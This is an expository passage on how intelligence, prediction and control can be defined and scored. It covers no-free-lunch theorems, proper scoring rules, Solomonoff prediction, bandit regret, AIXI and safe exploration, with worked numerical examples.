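A formula that gives all problems equal weight cannot rank methods, because every method then performs equally well on average. The physicist David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s in the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a sequence has three digits, each 0 or 1, and begins 1, 1. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the third digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a forecaster who expects the pattern to continue will be right as often as one who expects it to break.

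Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who test the same methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well on new cases. Almost everyone would still prefer the first scientist's approach, because they assume that real problems are not like the average of all possible ones. Wolpert says that nobody has stated this assumption precisely.

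The theorems don't imply that all methods are equally good in the real world. Wolpert uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in them. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which all methods perform equally well at finding, say, the highest point on a map. All the maps the methods might face must be equally likely, and shuffling the heights on any of them must produce another map in that set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet the second condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps, for instance, produces a field of spikes unlike any real landscape.

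Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because it gives simple environments more weight. They are right, but Wolpert is also right that arguments of this type just assume a particular distribution of problems. The theorems don't refute the formula, but they do mean that an agent can score above average only by being suited to the environments with the most weight, so no agent is more intelligent than another under every choice of weights.

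### An election among environments

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids using Kolmogorov complexity by comparing agents through a vote among environments. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Arrow's theorem implies that a single environment would decide every comparison if the number of environments were finite, but this need not happen when there are infinitely many.

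Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that are large enough to decide a comparison between two agents. For every set of environments, the list contains either that set or the set of all other environments, but never both. If two sets are on the list, so is their overlap, and so is any larger set that contains either of them. These rules prevent cycles in which Amal beats Bruno, Bruno beats Clara and Clara beats Amal. If Amal beats Bruno in one set on the list and Bruno beats Clara in another, then Amal beats Clara in the overlap, which is also on the list.

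The method gives a complete ranking without a dictator, but it has two serious drawbacks. Mathematicians can prove that a suitable ultrafilter exists, but they can't write one down. Also, no finite number of environments affects the result, so an agent could fail every test that anyone will ever run and still rank first.

Breadth doesn't improve an agent's ranking either. Alexander considers an agent that waits for its first observation and then behaves like one of two experts, such as a chess player or a translator. By his theorem, this agent always ties with one of the two. A list of winning sets has to contain either the set of environments in which the agent plays chess or the set in which it translates, and the environments outside that set then make no difference. Alexander concedes that his comparison is a "rather monolithic" approximation of intelligence. Its main advantage is that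 it is easier to reason about than Legg and Hutter's sum, which is why *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it instead.

### Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skill

Alexander also shows that performance in a single environment can't measure intelligence. If the environment involves no chance, a second agent can ignore everything it observes, repeat the first agent's actions from memory and earn the same reward. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related complaint about AI tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He says developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system any better at new tasks. OpenAI Five, for instance, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions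 had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over a given range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If Mei needs 100 games to reach a standard of chess that Tom reaches after 1,000, she has learned more efficiently, unless she had already spent years on a similar game.

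Universal intelligence also rewards fast learning from data, since an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. The two definitions differ in how they treat what an agent starts with. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of ready-made responses would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. On Chollet's definition, the table would show only the intelligence of whoever compiled it. Legg and Hutter also object to judging intelligence relative to resources. They argue that a rat that could solve problems as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But this example is about computing resources, not the knowledge and experience that Chollet's definition considers.

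Someone choosing a system to diagnose today's patients should care mostly about its present skill, however it was acquired. Chollet's definition would be more useful for choosing a system to cope with a new disease. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar middle position. It doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

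Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of unfamiliar puzzles that most people find easy. They are hard to solve by memorising, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Accuracy on them is also a poor measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It compares efficiency by cost, though, and a system that is cheap to run may have needed a lot of training.

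Chollet thinks it is a mistake to aim for universal intelligence, because intelligence always has a scope. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through all the towns on a small map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining town. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness, because a fit person can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on Venus. He adds that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", so his measure also requires choosing a scope.

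### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that humans are highly specialised and that their generality is an illusion. His example was chess, at which even the best humans are far worse than computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers) and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

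The following year, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

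These claims mostly don't conflict. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do with limited ones. Humans can also be general and still lose to a computer at chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but if someone had changed the rules, Kasparov would still have played well, while Deep Blue would have needed reprogramming. Whether a mind that can learn law, surgery and chess, but not four-dimensional geometry, is general depends largely on how we define "general".

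LeCun and Hassabis may disagree more about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. But those theorems concern averages over all possible problems and do not determine the result for two particular ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for a system's capacity. Experiments would be needed to show which happens with proteins and laundry.

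Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorems to dismiss universal intelligence as an unfeasible goal, adding that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They overlook that the formula gives nearly all the weight to a finite number of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough period. But the table of memorised actions would be too large for anyone to build, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the goal is unfeasible in practice. Their better argument for this is that planning can require an impossible amount of computation when an agent has to be ready for any environment.

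Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This is at least as ambitious as many definitions of AGI, and close to what Hassabis means by general, except that it requires the system to surpass people. The proposed measure is how fast a system learns new tasks. But if each of two systems learns some tasks faster than the other, ranking them still depends on how much each task counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "utility" undefined.

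## Prediction: how it is scored and where it stops

Prediction should be easier to measure than intelligence as a whole, because an examiner can check it against what happens. A predictor takes in observations and a question with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which will prove true. It assigns the answers probabilities that add up to 1. A scoring rule then converts those probabilities and the actual outcome into a number.

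### Why the obvious score fails

Suppose Ruth, the driver who forecasts traffic, believes there is an 80 percent chance that the ring road will jam. The simplest way to grade her is to award the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she honestly reports 80 percent, she gets 0.8 points when the road jams and 0.2 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she exaggerates and reports 100 percent, she gets 1 point when the road jams and 0 when it doesn't, which raises her expected score to 0.80.

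The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same example but gives 0.64 for the honest report. That figure omits the 0.04 she expects to earn from the less likely outcome. The conclusion still holds, since the corrected figure of 0.68 is less than 0.80.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by reporting something other than her real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the raw probability fails this test despite its intuitive appeal. Two rules that pass are the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and the logarithmic score, $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Ruth's expected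 results are:

| Ruth's report | Raw probability (higher is better) | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| **80%** | 0.68 | **0.16** | **0.50** |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 100% | **0.80** | 0.20 | infinite |

The last penalty is infinite because one time in five she will have given no chance at all to what happened.

### What singles out the logarithm

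Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, but the logarithmic score is also local, which means that it depends only on the probability given to the answer that turned out to be true. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, cite the result that, for questions with more than two answers, every proper local rule is the logarithmic score, apart from a change of units and an amount that depends only on the outcome. For example, two forecasters might both give rain a 60 percent chance, with one dividing the rest equally between snow and dry weather and the other putting it all on dry weather. If it rains, their logarithmic penalties are equal, but their Brier penalties, summed over the three answers, are 0.24 and 0.32. With only two answers, every rule is local, because the probability of "no" follows from the probability of "yes".

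Yudkowsky and Soares choose the logarithm for a different property, which is that splitting a question into parts doesn't change the total score. If a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8 and dry ground under a blue sky a probability of 0.9, the probability of both is 0.72. The penalties for the two parts add up to 0.33, which is also the penalty for the combination. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows this for independent events. It also holds for related events, such as sky and ground, if the second probability takes the first answer into account. A local rule with this property must be logarithmic, even for yes-or-no questions, because logarithms are the only continuous functions that turn products into sums.

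Yudkowsky and Soares overstate their case when they conclude that there is roughly one really good way to evaluate predictions, because people can reasonably reject locality, the requirement that a forecast be scored only on the probability it gave to what actually happened. If tomorrow's temperature is 20 degrees, someone who was nearly sure of 21 did better than someone who was nearly sure of 35, but a local rule can give both the same penalty. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have proposed rules that give credit for near misses.

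The choice of rule matters because different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Suppose a river floods in 2 percent of weeks. Each week, Asif puts the chance at 0.01 percent and Bea at 8 percent. Asif has the lower average Brier penalty (0.020 against 0.023), but Bea has the lower average logarithmic penalty (0.13 against 0.18).

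Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that explains such reversals. A proper score for yes-or-no questions is in effect an average over people who must act on the forecast and who differ in how much harm needless action does them compared with failing to act. The Brier score weights all these people equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those for whom one mistake is much worse than the other. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), needless cancer treatment does a hundredth as much harm as a missed cancer. The doctor should then treat at any probability above about 1 percent, so it matters to her whether the true figure is 0.1 percent or 3 percent, but hardly matters whether it is 60 or 70 percent.

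### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. She discriminates well if she gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Ines says 50 percent every morning, so her forecasts are calibrated but don't discriminate at all. Jonas says 90 percent on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. He says 10 percent on the other 50, and it rains on 5, so his forecasts are calibrated and discriminate well. Kemi sorts the days exactly as Jonas does but says 60 percent and 40 percent, which discriminates just as well but is poorly calibrated.

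| | Uncertainty | Minus discrimination | Plus miscalibration | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Jonas** | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Kemi** | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Uncertainty is the penalty for always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. Discrimination is the squared gap between that frequency and the frequency in each group of days (0.4²), and miscalibration is the squared gap between the forecast probability and how often it rained in each group (0.3²). The encyclopedia entry *Scoring rule* gives a similar breakdown for proper scores in general.

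Ines is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. Her forecasts carry no information about which days will be wet, so no one can correct them, whereas anyone who knows Kemi's record can correct hers by reading 60% as 90% and 40% as 10%. So even on a single type of question, one score combines knowledge of the weather with knowledge of how far to trust one's own judgment.

### Solomonoff's bound

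With unlimited computing power, a single predictor could learn almost any pattern. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, the one built into AIXI, starts with every computable process as a hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Suppose it watches a string of 0s and 1s produced by a process $\mu$. At step *t*, it gives the next digit a probability $M_t$ of being 1, while the true probability is $\mu_t$. Solomonoff proved that

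$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + c$$

$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, and *c* is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The left-hand side is the expected total squared error over an infinite future. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof uses the logarithmic score. The true process has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ among the hypotheses, so the predictor assigns the observed digits at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true process assigns them. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total penalty is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ greater than that of a forecaster who knows the true process, however long the string. At each step, the expected extra penalty is at least as large as the squared error, so the expected total of the squared errors is also at most $K(\mu)\ln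 2$.

For a process with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 69, ignoring the constant. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor should be that far off at most about 6,900 times, however long it runs. If the process involves no chance, the bound in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* implies that the predictor guesses the wrong digit fewer than 140 times.

The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. A process can print zeros for a year and then switch to something complicated, and the predictor may make most of its mistakes after the switch.

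### Why no computer can run it

Calculating the universal predictor's forecast exactly would require knowing which of infinitely many programs print the digits seen so far. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether they ever will. Running more programs for longer can improve the estimate, but we can't know how close it is to the exact forecast.

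*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) sets out an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computer can run the universal predictor, however clever the method. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a string of binary digits that it fails to learn. Each digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the predictor never gives the actual next digit more than a 50 percent chance. A computer can generate this string by running the predictor and doing the opposite, so by Solomonoff's theorem the universal predictor would learn it. The universal predictor therefore can't be one that a computer can run.

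The argument also means that every predictor anyone can build fails to learn some computable pattern that another predictor could learn, so none is the best at everything.

### Which questions count

Predictors that can actually be built also differ on ordinary questions. Suppose Priya's average Brier penalty is 0.10 on weather and 0.24 on elections, and Stefan's is 0.18 on both. If half the questions are about weather, Priya is ahead, with 0.17 against 0.18. If only a quarter are, she is behind, with 0.205 against 0.18. Proper scoring can show who is better on each subject, but someone still has to choose how much each subject counts in an overall ranking.

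Comparing forecasters who answered different questions is even harder. Someone who predicts a 1 percent chance of rain every day in a desert can get a tiny penalty without any skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up skill with how predictable the events are. Meteorologists often correct for this by measuring improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain. But the corrected scores are generally not proper, so they can bring back an incentive to misreport.

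### Watching and intervening

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. Forecasting what will happen and forecasting what would happen if someone intervened are different tasks, and the numbers can point in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
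|---|---|---|
| **Mild cases** | 19 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| **Severe cases** | 40 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| **All patients** | 59 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Someone who knows only that a patient took the drug should forecast a 59 percent chance of recovery, compared with 80 percent for a patient who didn't. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 69.5 percent to 72.5 percent, and giving it to nobody would lower the rate to 65 percent. A forecaster who knew only the bottom row could predict new patients' recoveries well for years and still believe the drug was harmful. She couldn't discover her mistake from more data of the same kind. She would need to know how ill the patients were, or to see the results of an experiment.

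Forecasts about interventions are also harder to grade. If we forecast what will happen to a patient with a drug and without it, we can check only one of the two forecasts, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Solomonoff's bound has the same limitation, since it covers the observations that are actually made and not those that would have followed a different action.

### Ceilings from noise and chaos

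If the best available evidence gives an event an 80 percent chance, no forecaster can expect a Brier penalty below 0.16 or a logarithmic penalty below 0.50. For a fair coin, the limits are 0.25 and 0.69, and a person and a superhuman machine both get these scores by forecasting 50 percent.

Better evidence can sometimes raise the limit on how accurate predictions can be. Someone who measured a coin's spin as it left the thumb could predict the result correctly more than 50 percent of the time. But on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no measurement can reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so that limit is permanent.

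Chaotic systems can follow exact rules without randomness and still be unpredictable in practice, because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops its whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. An error of one thousandth also doubles at each step, and after ten steps it is as large as the whole range. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely adds only about twenty steps. Intelligence can help build better instruments, but every additional twenty steps requires another millionfold increase in precision. The atmosphere is also chaotic, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at around two weeks. Longer-term averages can remain predictable, such as the difference in temperature between January and July.

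### Do good predictors converge?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds with the same starting information will tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check predictions against. They say control, which they call steering, does not converge in this way.

If two forecasters have the same evidence and both approach the best possible score on a question under a strictly proper scoring rule, their probabilities must, by definition, approach each other. We need evidence to know whether more data or computing power will bring different minds close to that score.

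A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which Neth uses, shows that if two predictors agree about which events have zero probability, each should be certain that their forecasts will merge as they see more shared data. All versions of Solomonoff's predictor meet this condition, whatever their reference machines, but the theorem puts no limit on how much data merging takes. For example, after ten zeros, one version may expect another zero while a second, built on a stranger programming language, expects a one.

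Predictors that a computer can run may not meet the condition. Suppose Lena is certain that a string of digits comes from a fair coin, while Marek thinks it equally likely that the string comes from a fair coin or is zeros forever. After twenty zeros, Marek is almost certain that the next digit will be zero. Lena still says 50 percent, and would say the same after a million zeros, because she gave an endless run of zeros no chance at the start. Neth shows that two computable approximations of Solomonoff's predictor can disagree in this way, and that shared evidence may even push them towards maximal disagreement.

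Yudkowsky and Soares could rightly reply that Lena is just a bad predictor of this string. Neth's result shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that it is rare. Competent forecasters who see the same data mostly agree about tomorrow's weather. They agree less reliably on questions that observation seldom settles, such as the effect of an untested drug.

The comparison with steering is also slightly unfair, because it gives the predictors the same question but lets the controllers have different goals. Two good drivers who both want to reach the airport will both get there, while two good forecasters interested in different subjects may share few opinions. But once someone has asked Ruth whether the ring road will jam, the traffic determines the right answer, and no similar fact determines where Colin ought to drive.

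## Control: how it is scored and what makes it harder

A controller takes observations, a set of available actions and a goal, and outputs actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a policy that takes the goal as an input along with the observations. A thermostat has one observation (the temperature), two actions (heating on or off) and a set temperature as its goal. A chess program sees the whole board, usually has about thirty legal moves and aims for checkmate. A project manager who must open a hospital wing by June gets her observations from emails, meetings and walks round the site. Nobody could list all her possible actions, which include hiring a second electrician, cutting the atrium from the plans and phoning the minister.

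### Success rates, rewards and regret

The simplest score for control is the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose Farah and Goran each manage ten projects, and the goal is to finish each one on time. Farah finishes nine on time and the tenth two years late, while Goran finishes all ten a week late. Farah reaches the goal 90 percent of the time and Goran never does. But if a manager loses one point for each week of delay, Farah loses 104 points and Goran loses 10. Accumulated reward, the sum of such points, can therefore reverse a ranking by success rate. The client has to say which score matters, and doing so specifies the goal more exactly.

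Both grades also depend on how hard the task is. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either fix a broken machine or find an engineer and alert them. If the repair works 60 percent of the time and searching for the engineer succeeds 90 percent of the time, a robot that always attempts the repair achieves two thirds of the best possible success rate, so its failure rate relative to the best policy is one third. In a building with no engineer, attempting the repair would be the best policy, and the same robot would have a relative failure rate of zero. Regret also corrects for difficulty, by subtracting the agent's reward from the reward the best available strategy would have obtained.

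To calculate regret, the examiner must know how well the best strategy would have done. The examiner can easily work this out for the robot, but nobody knows the best way to build a hospital wing, or even the best first move in chess. By contrast, an examiner can grade Ruth's traffic forecasts without being able to produce better ones. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a further difficulty when an opponent reacts to the agent. If a casino owner adjusts the slot machines after watching a gambler play, the recorded payouts don't show what the gambler would have won with a different strategy, because the owner would have set the machines differently.

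### The goal as a free parameter

Arriving at the airport counts as good control only for someone who meant to go there. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore call the destination a free parameter of steering. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, work towards opposite outcomes. A general measure of control has to cover many goals for this reason.

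Averaging over goals works only if the agent can find out which goal it is being graded on. Suppose the list of goals includes the opposite of each goal, with equal weight. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees scores 1 for keeping the room at 20 and 0 for keeping it away from 20, so it averages one half. Any system that behaves the same way whatever the goal also averages one half, including a chess program that plays to win even when the task is to lose. Very low scores are informative too. Leike and Hutter note that reversing the rewards turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so scoring as low as possible takes as much skill as scoring as high as possible.

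Richens and colleagues require the agent to stay within a given failure rate on every goal of up to *n* successive steps, so they don't have to choose weights. This still leaves two numbers to compare, the failure rate and *n*. We can't rank an agent that fails 1 percent of the time on goals of up to five steps against one that fails 30 percent of the time on goals of up to fifty unless we decide how much long tasks matter.

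### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed under what conditions a single number can represent a goal. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, her rankings are transitive, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't reverse her ranking of them, and she treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. She then chooses as if she were maximising the average of a utility function. For example, suppose Colin is indifferent between certainly reaching the airport an hour late and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of being on time and a 30 percent chance of missing his flight. If we give being on time a utility of 1 and missing the flight a utility of 0, arriving an hour late has a utility of 0.7.

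This justifies grading by expected reward, but utilities of 27, 30 and 20 would describe Colin equally well, because utility is measured on an interval scale, like Celsius. Someone must therefore choose a common scale before averaging performance over different goals, as Legg and Hutter do by capping total reward at 1.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also starts from gambles with known probabilities, so Yudkowsky and Soares slightly overstate the theorem when they say it yields beliefs as well as wants. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Neither result shows how to find a good action. Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid the kind of rationality assumptions both results need, because current AI agents don't satisfy them.

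A utility function can fit any behaviour if nothing limits what counts as a goal. Aesop's fox, who jumps for the grapes and then refuses them, would show perfect control if he wanted to do both in that order. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say only that no simple, unchanging utility function describes him.

### Exploration

A controller learns only the result of the action it chose, whereas a weather forecaster can check every forecast it might have made against the actual weather. For example, suppose a gambler plays one of 100 slot machines in each of 10,000 rounds, and each machine pays between 0 and 1 per round. Her regret is the total that the best single machine would have paid over all the rounds, minus her own winnings.

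Suppose first that she can see what every machine paid, including those she didn't play. She starts by choosing among them at random with equal weights. After each round she increases every machine's weight according to its payout, by about 6 percent for a payout of 1. A theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, guarantees that with *T* rounds and *N* machines her expected regret is at most

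$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\times 4.605}{2}}\approx 152$$

If she sees only the payout of the machine she played, the best methods have a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$, or 1,000. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain why. With 10,000 rounds and 100 machines, at least one machine gets no more than 100 tries. Suppose 99 machines pay out half the time and one pays out 60 percent of the time. After 100 tries each, two or three of the ordinary machines will probably also have paid out at least 60 times. A gambler who can't identify the good machine loses about 0.1 per round, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

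The 152 is a guaranteed maximum, while the 1,000 is only an order of magnitude. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a minimum of a twentieth of that 1,000, or 50, and a simple method called Exp3 guarantees a maximum of about 3,035. For 100 machines, these bounds don't strictly prove that seeing less increases the loss. They do from about 1,500 machines upwards, where the proven minimum for a gambler who sees only her own payouts exceeds the guaranteed maximum for one who sees everything. According to *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018), the lack of information in effect multiplies the number of rounds needed by the number of options, so a gambler with 100 machines needs about 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average loss per round.

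Exp3 gives more weight to losses on rarely chosen machines by dividing each observed loss by the probability of playing that machine. If a machine had a 2 percent chance of being played and lost 0.5 when played, Exp3 records a loss of 25. It records zero for every machine not played. The recorded loss is correct on average, since 2 percent of 25 is 0.5, but it is very noisy.

Always choosing the option that has done best so far works well when the payouts of all the options are visible. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) notes that if each slot machine's odds stay fixed, this strategy's regret stays bounded when the player sees every machine's payout, but grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the player sees only the chosen machine's. For example, a diner who has a bad first meal at the best restaurant in town and never goes back will not find out that it is better than the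 restaurants she keeps choosing.

AIXI, the ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a perfect planner, also isn't guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, according to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start exploiting what it knows while it still knows little, so its initial biases can last forever.

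The reference machine makes AIXI stick to a fixed policy by giving it a strong initial belief that any departure leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, its observations match what this belief predicts, so no evidence ever weakens it. If AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each digit of a binary string it guesses correctly, and the fixed policy is right only every third time, AIXI still follows the policy and does worse than random guessing. It nevertheless learns to predict its own rewards correctly. If it maximized only the next reward, the threat would no longer keep it to the policy, and it would guess well.

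### Traps

Control is harder when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Tossing a coin gives an even chance of success, and no strategy can guarantee a better one. A predictor of a fixed string never faces this problem, because a wrong forecast doesn't change the next digit.

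Theorists often respond by lowering the standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step meets this standard, because no action could earn it any reward afterwards.

Meeting the standard in every computable environment is dangerous for the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that no sequence of actions brings near-maximum reward forever. An agent that meets the strong form of the standard then has to keep trying everything, since something untried might always be better. So for any event, the agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own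 destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent like AIXI may instead explore too little to find the best policy.

These theorems show that success can't be guaranteed for agents that can't dismiss any computable environment in advance, though such agents may still succeed. A learner driver doesn't have to test whether driving off a cliff leads somewhere good, because she already knows about cliffs and has an instructor beside her. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can ask a mentor for help. It multiplies the chances of surviving each round instead of adding up rewards, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor forever or almost certainly cause a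 catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to be learned in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often and still approach the mentor's level of safety. A later paper by Plaut and his co-authors extends this result to earning high reward, provided that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

### Search

Exploration and traps are burdens only because the agent doesn't know what its actions would do. If someone gave it a correct answer to every question of the form "what would happen if I did this?", it could learn about cliffs without driving off one. Chess players already have these answers for single moves, since the rules determine which position follows. Choosing a good move is still hard because it depends on the replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. With thirty legal moves per turn, looking six turns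 ahead, three for each side, means considering 729 million sequences, and for a game of eighty turns the number of sequences has 119 digits.

Project managers have the same problem. Twenty jobs that can be done in any order allow about 2.4 billion billion schedules, and knowing exactly how long each job takes doesn't reduce that number. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a related case, in which someone divides work among several projects and knows the probabilities of everything that could happen to each. They call the remaining problem "essentially of computational nature".

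A chess or Go program can't examine every sequence, so it has to decide which ones deserve attention. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe how the Go program MoGo treated this as a slot-machine problem, with simulated games in place of coins. One version of the rule picks the move with the highest value of

$$\text{average result}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}$$

where *t* is the number of simulations so far and *s* is how many of them tried that move. If one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and another 5 of 10, their values are about 0.91 and 1.47, so the program tries the second move next. It explores inside its own calculations, where mistakes cost only time.

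Prediction sometimes takes search too. Forecasting the position after a given move takes none, but forecasting who will win with best play from both sides takes as much search as playing well. Control needs search more often because choosing a good action nearly always means answering a question of the second, harder kind.

### When estimation and control can be designed apart

In some problems, an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the best possible performance. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) reviews the classic case, in which the system is linear (effects are proportional to causes and add up), the noise follows the bell curve, and the penalties for error and effort grow with their squares. The best controller multiplies the best estimate of the system's state by a fixed schedule of numbers,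 called gains. The engineer can calculate the gains without knowing how noisy the sensors are, and the estimate without knowing the penalties.

A single step shows why. Suppose a room is *x* degrees away from its target. The controller doesn't know *x* exactly, but has an estimate *m* with variance *v*. Changing the temperature by *u* degrees costs *u*², and the remaining error is squared too. The expected cost is

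$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+u)^2\right]+u^2=(m+u)^2+v+u^2$$

The best choice is *u* = −*m*/2 whatever *v* is. If the room seems two degrees too cold, the controller should warm it by one degree, no matter how accurate the estimate is.

With many steps, an action could also affect how uncertain later estimates are, except in a linear system, where the estimator can subtract the known effects of past actions from its readings. Georgiou and Lindquist show that this exception is harder to prove than it looks when time is continuous, and that many early accounts assumed it.

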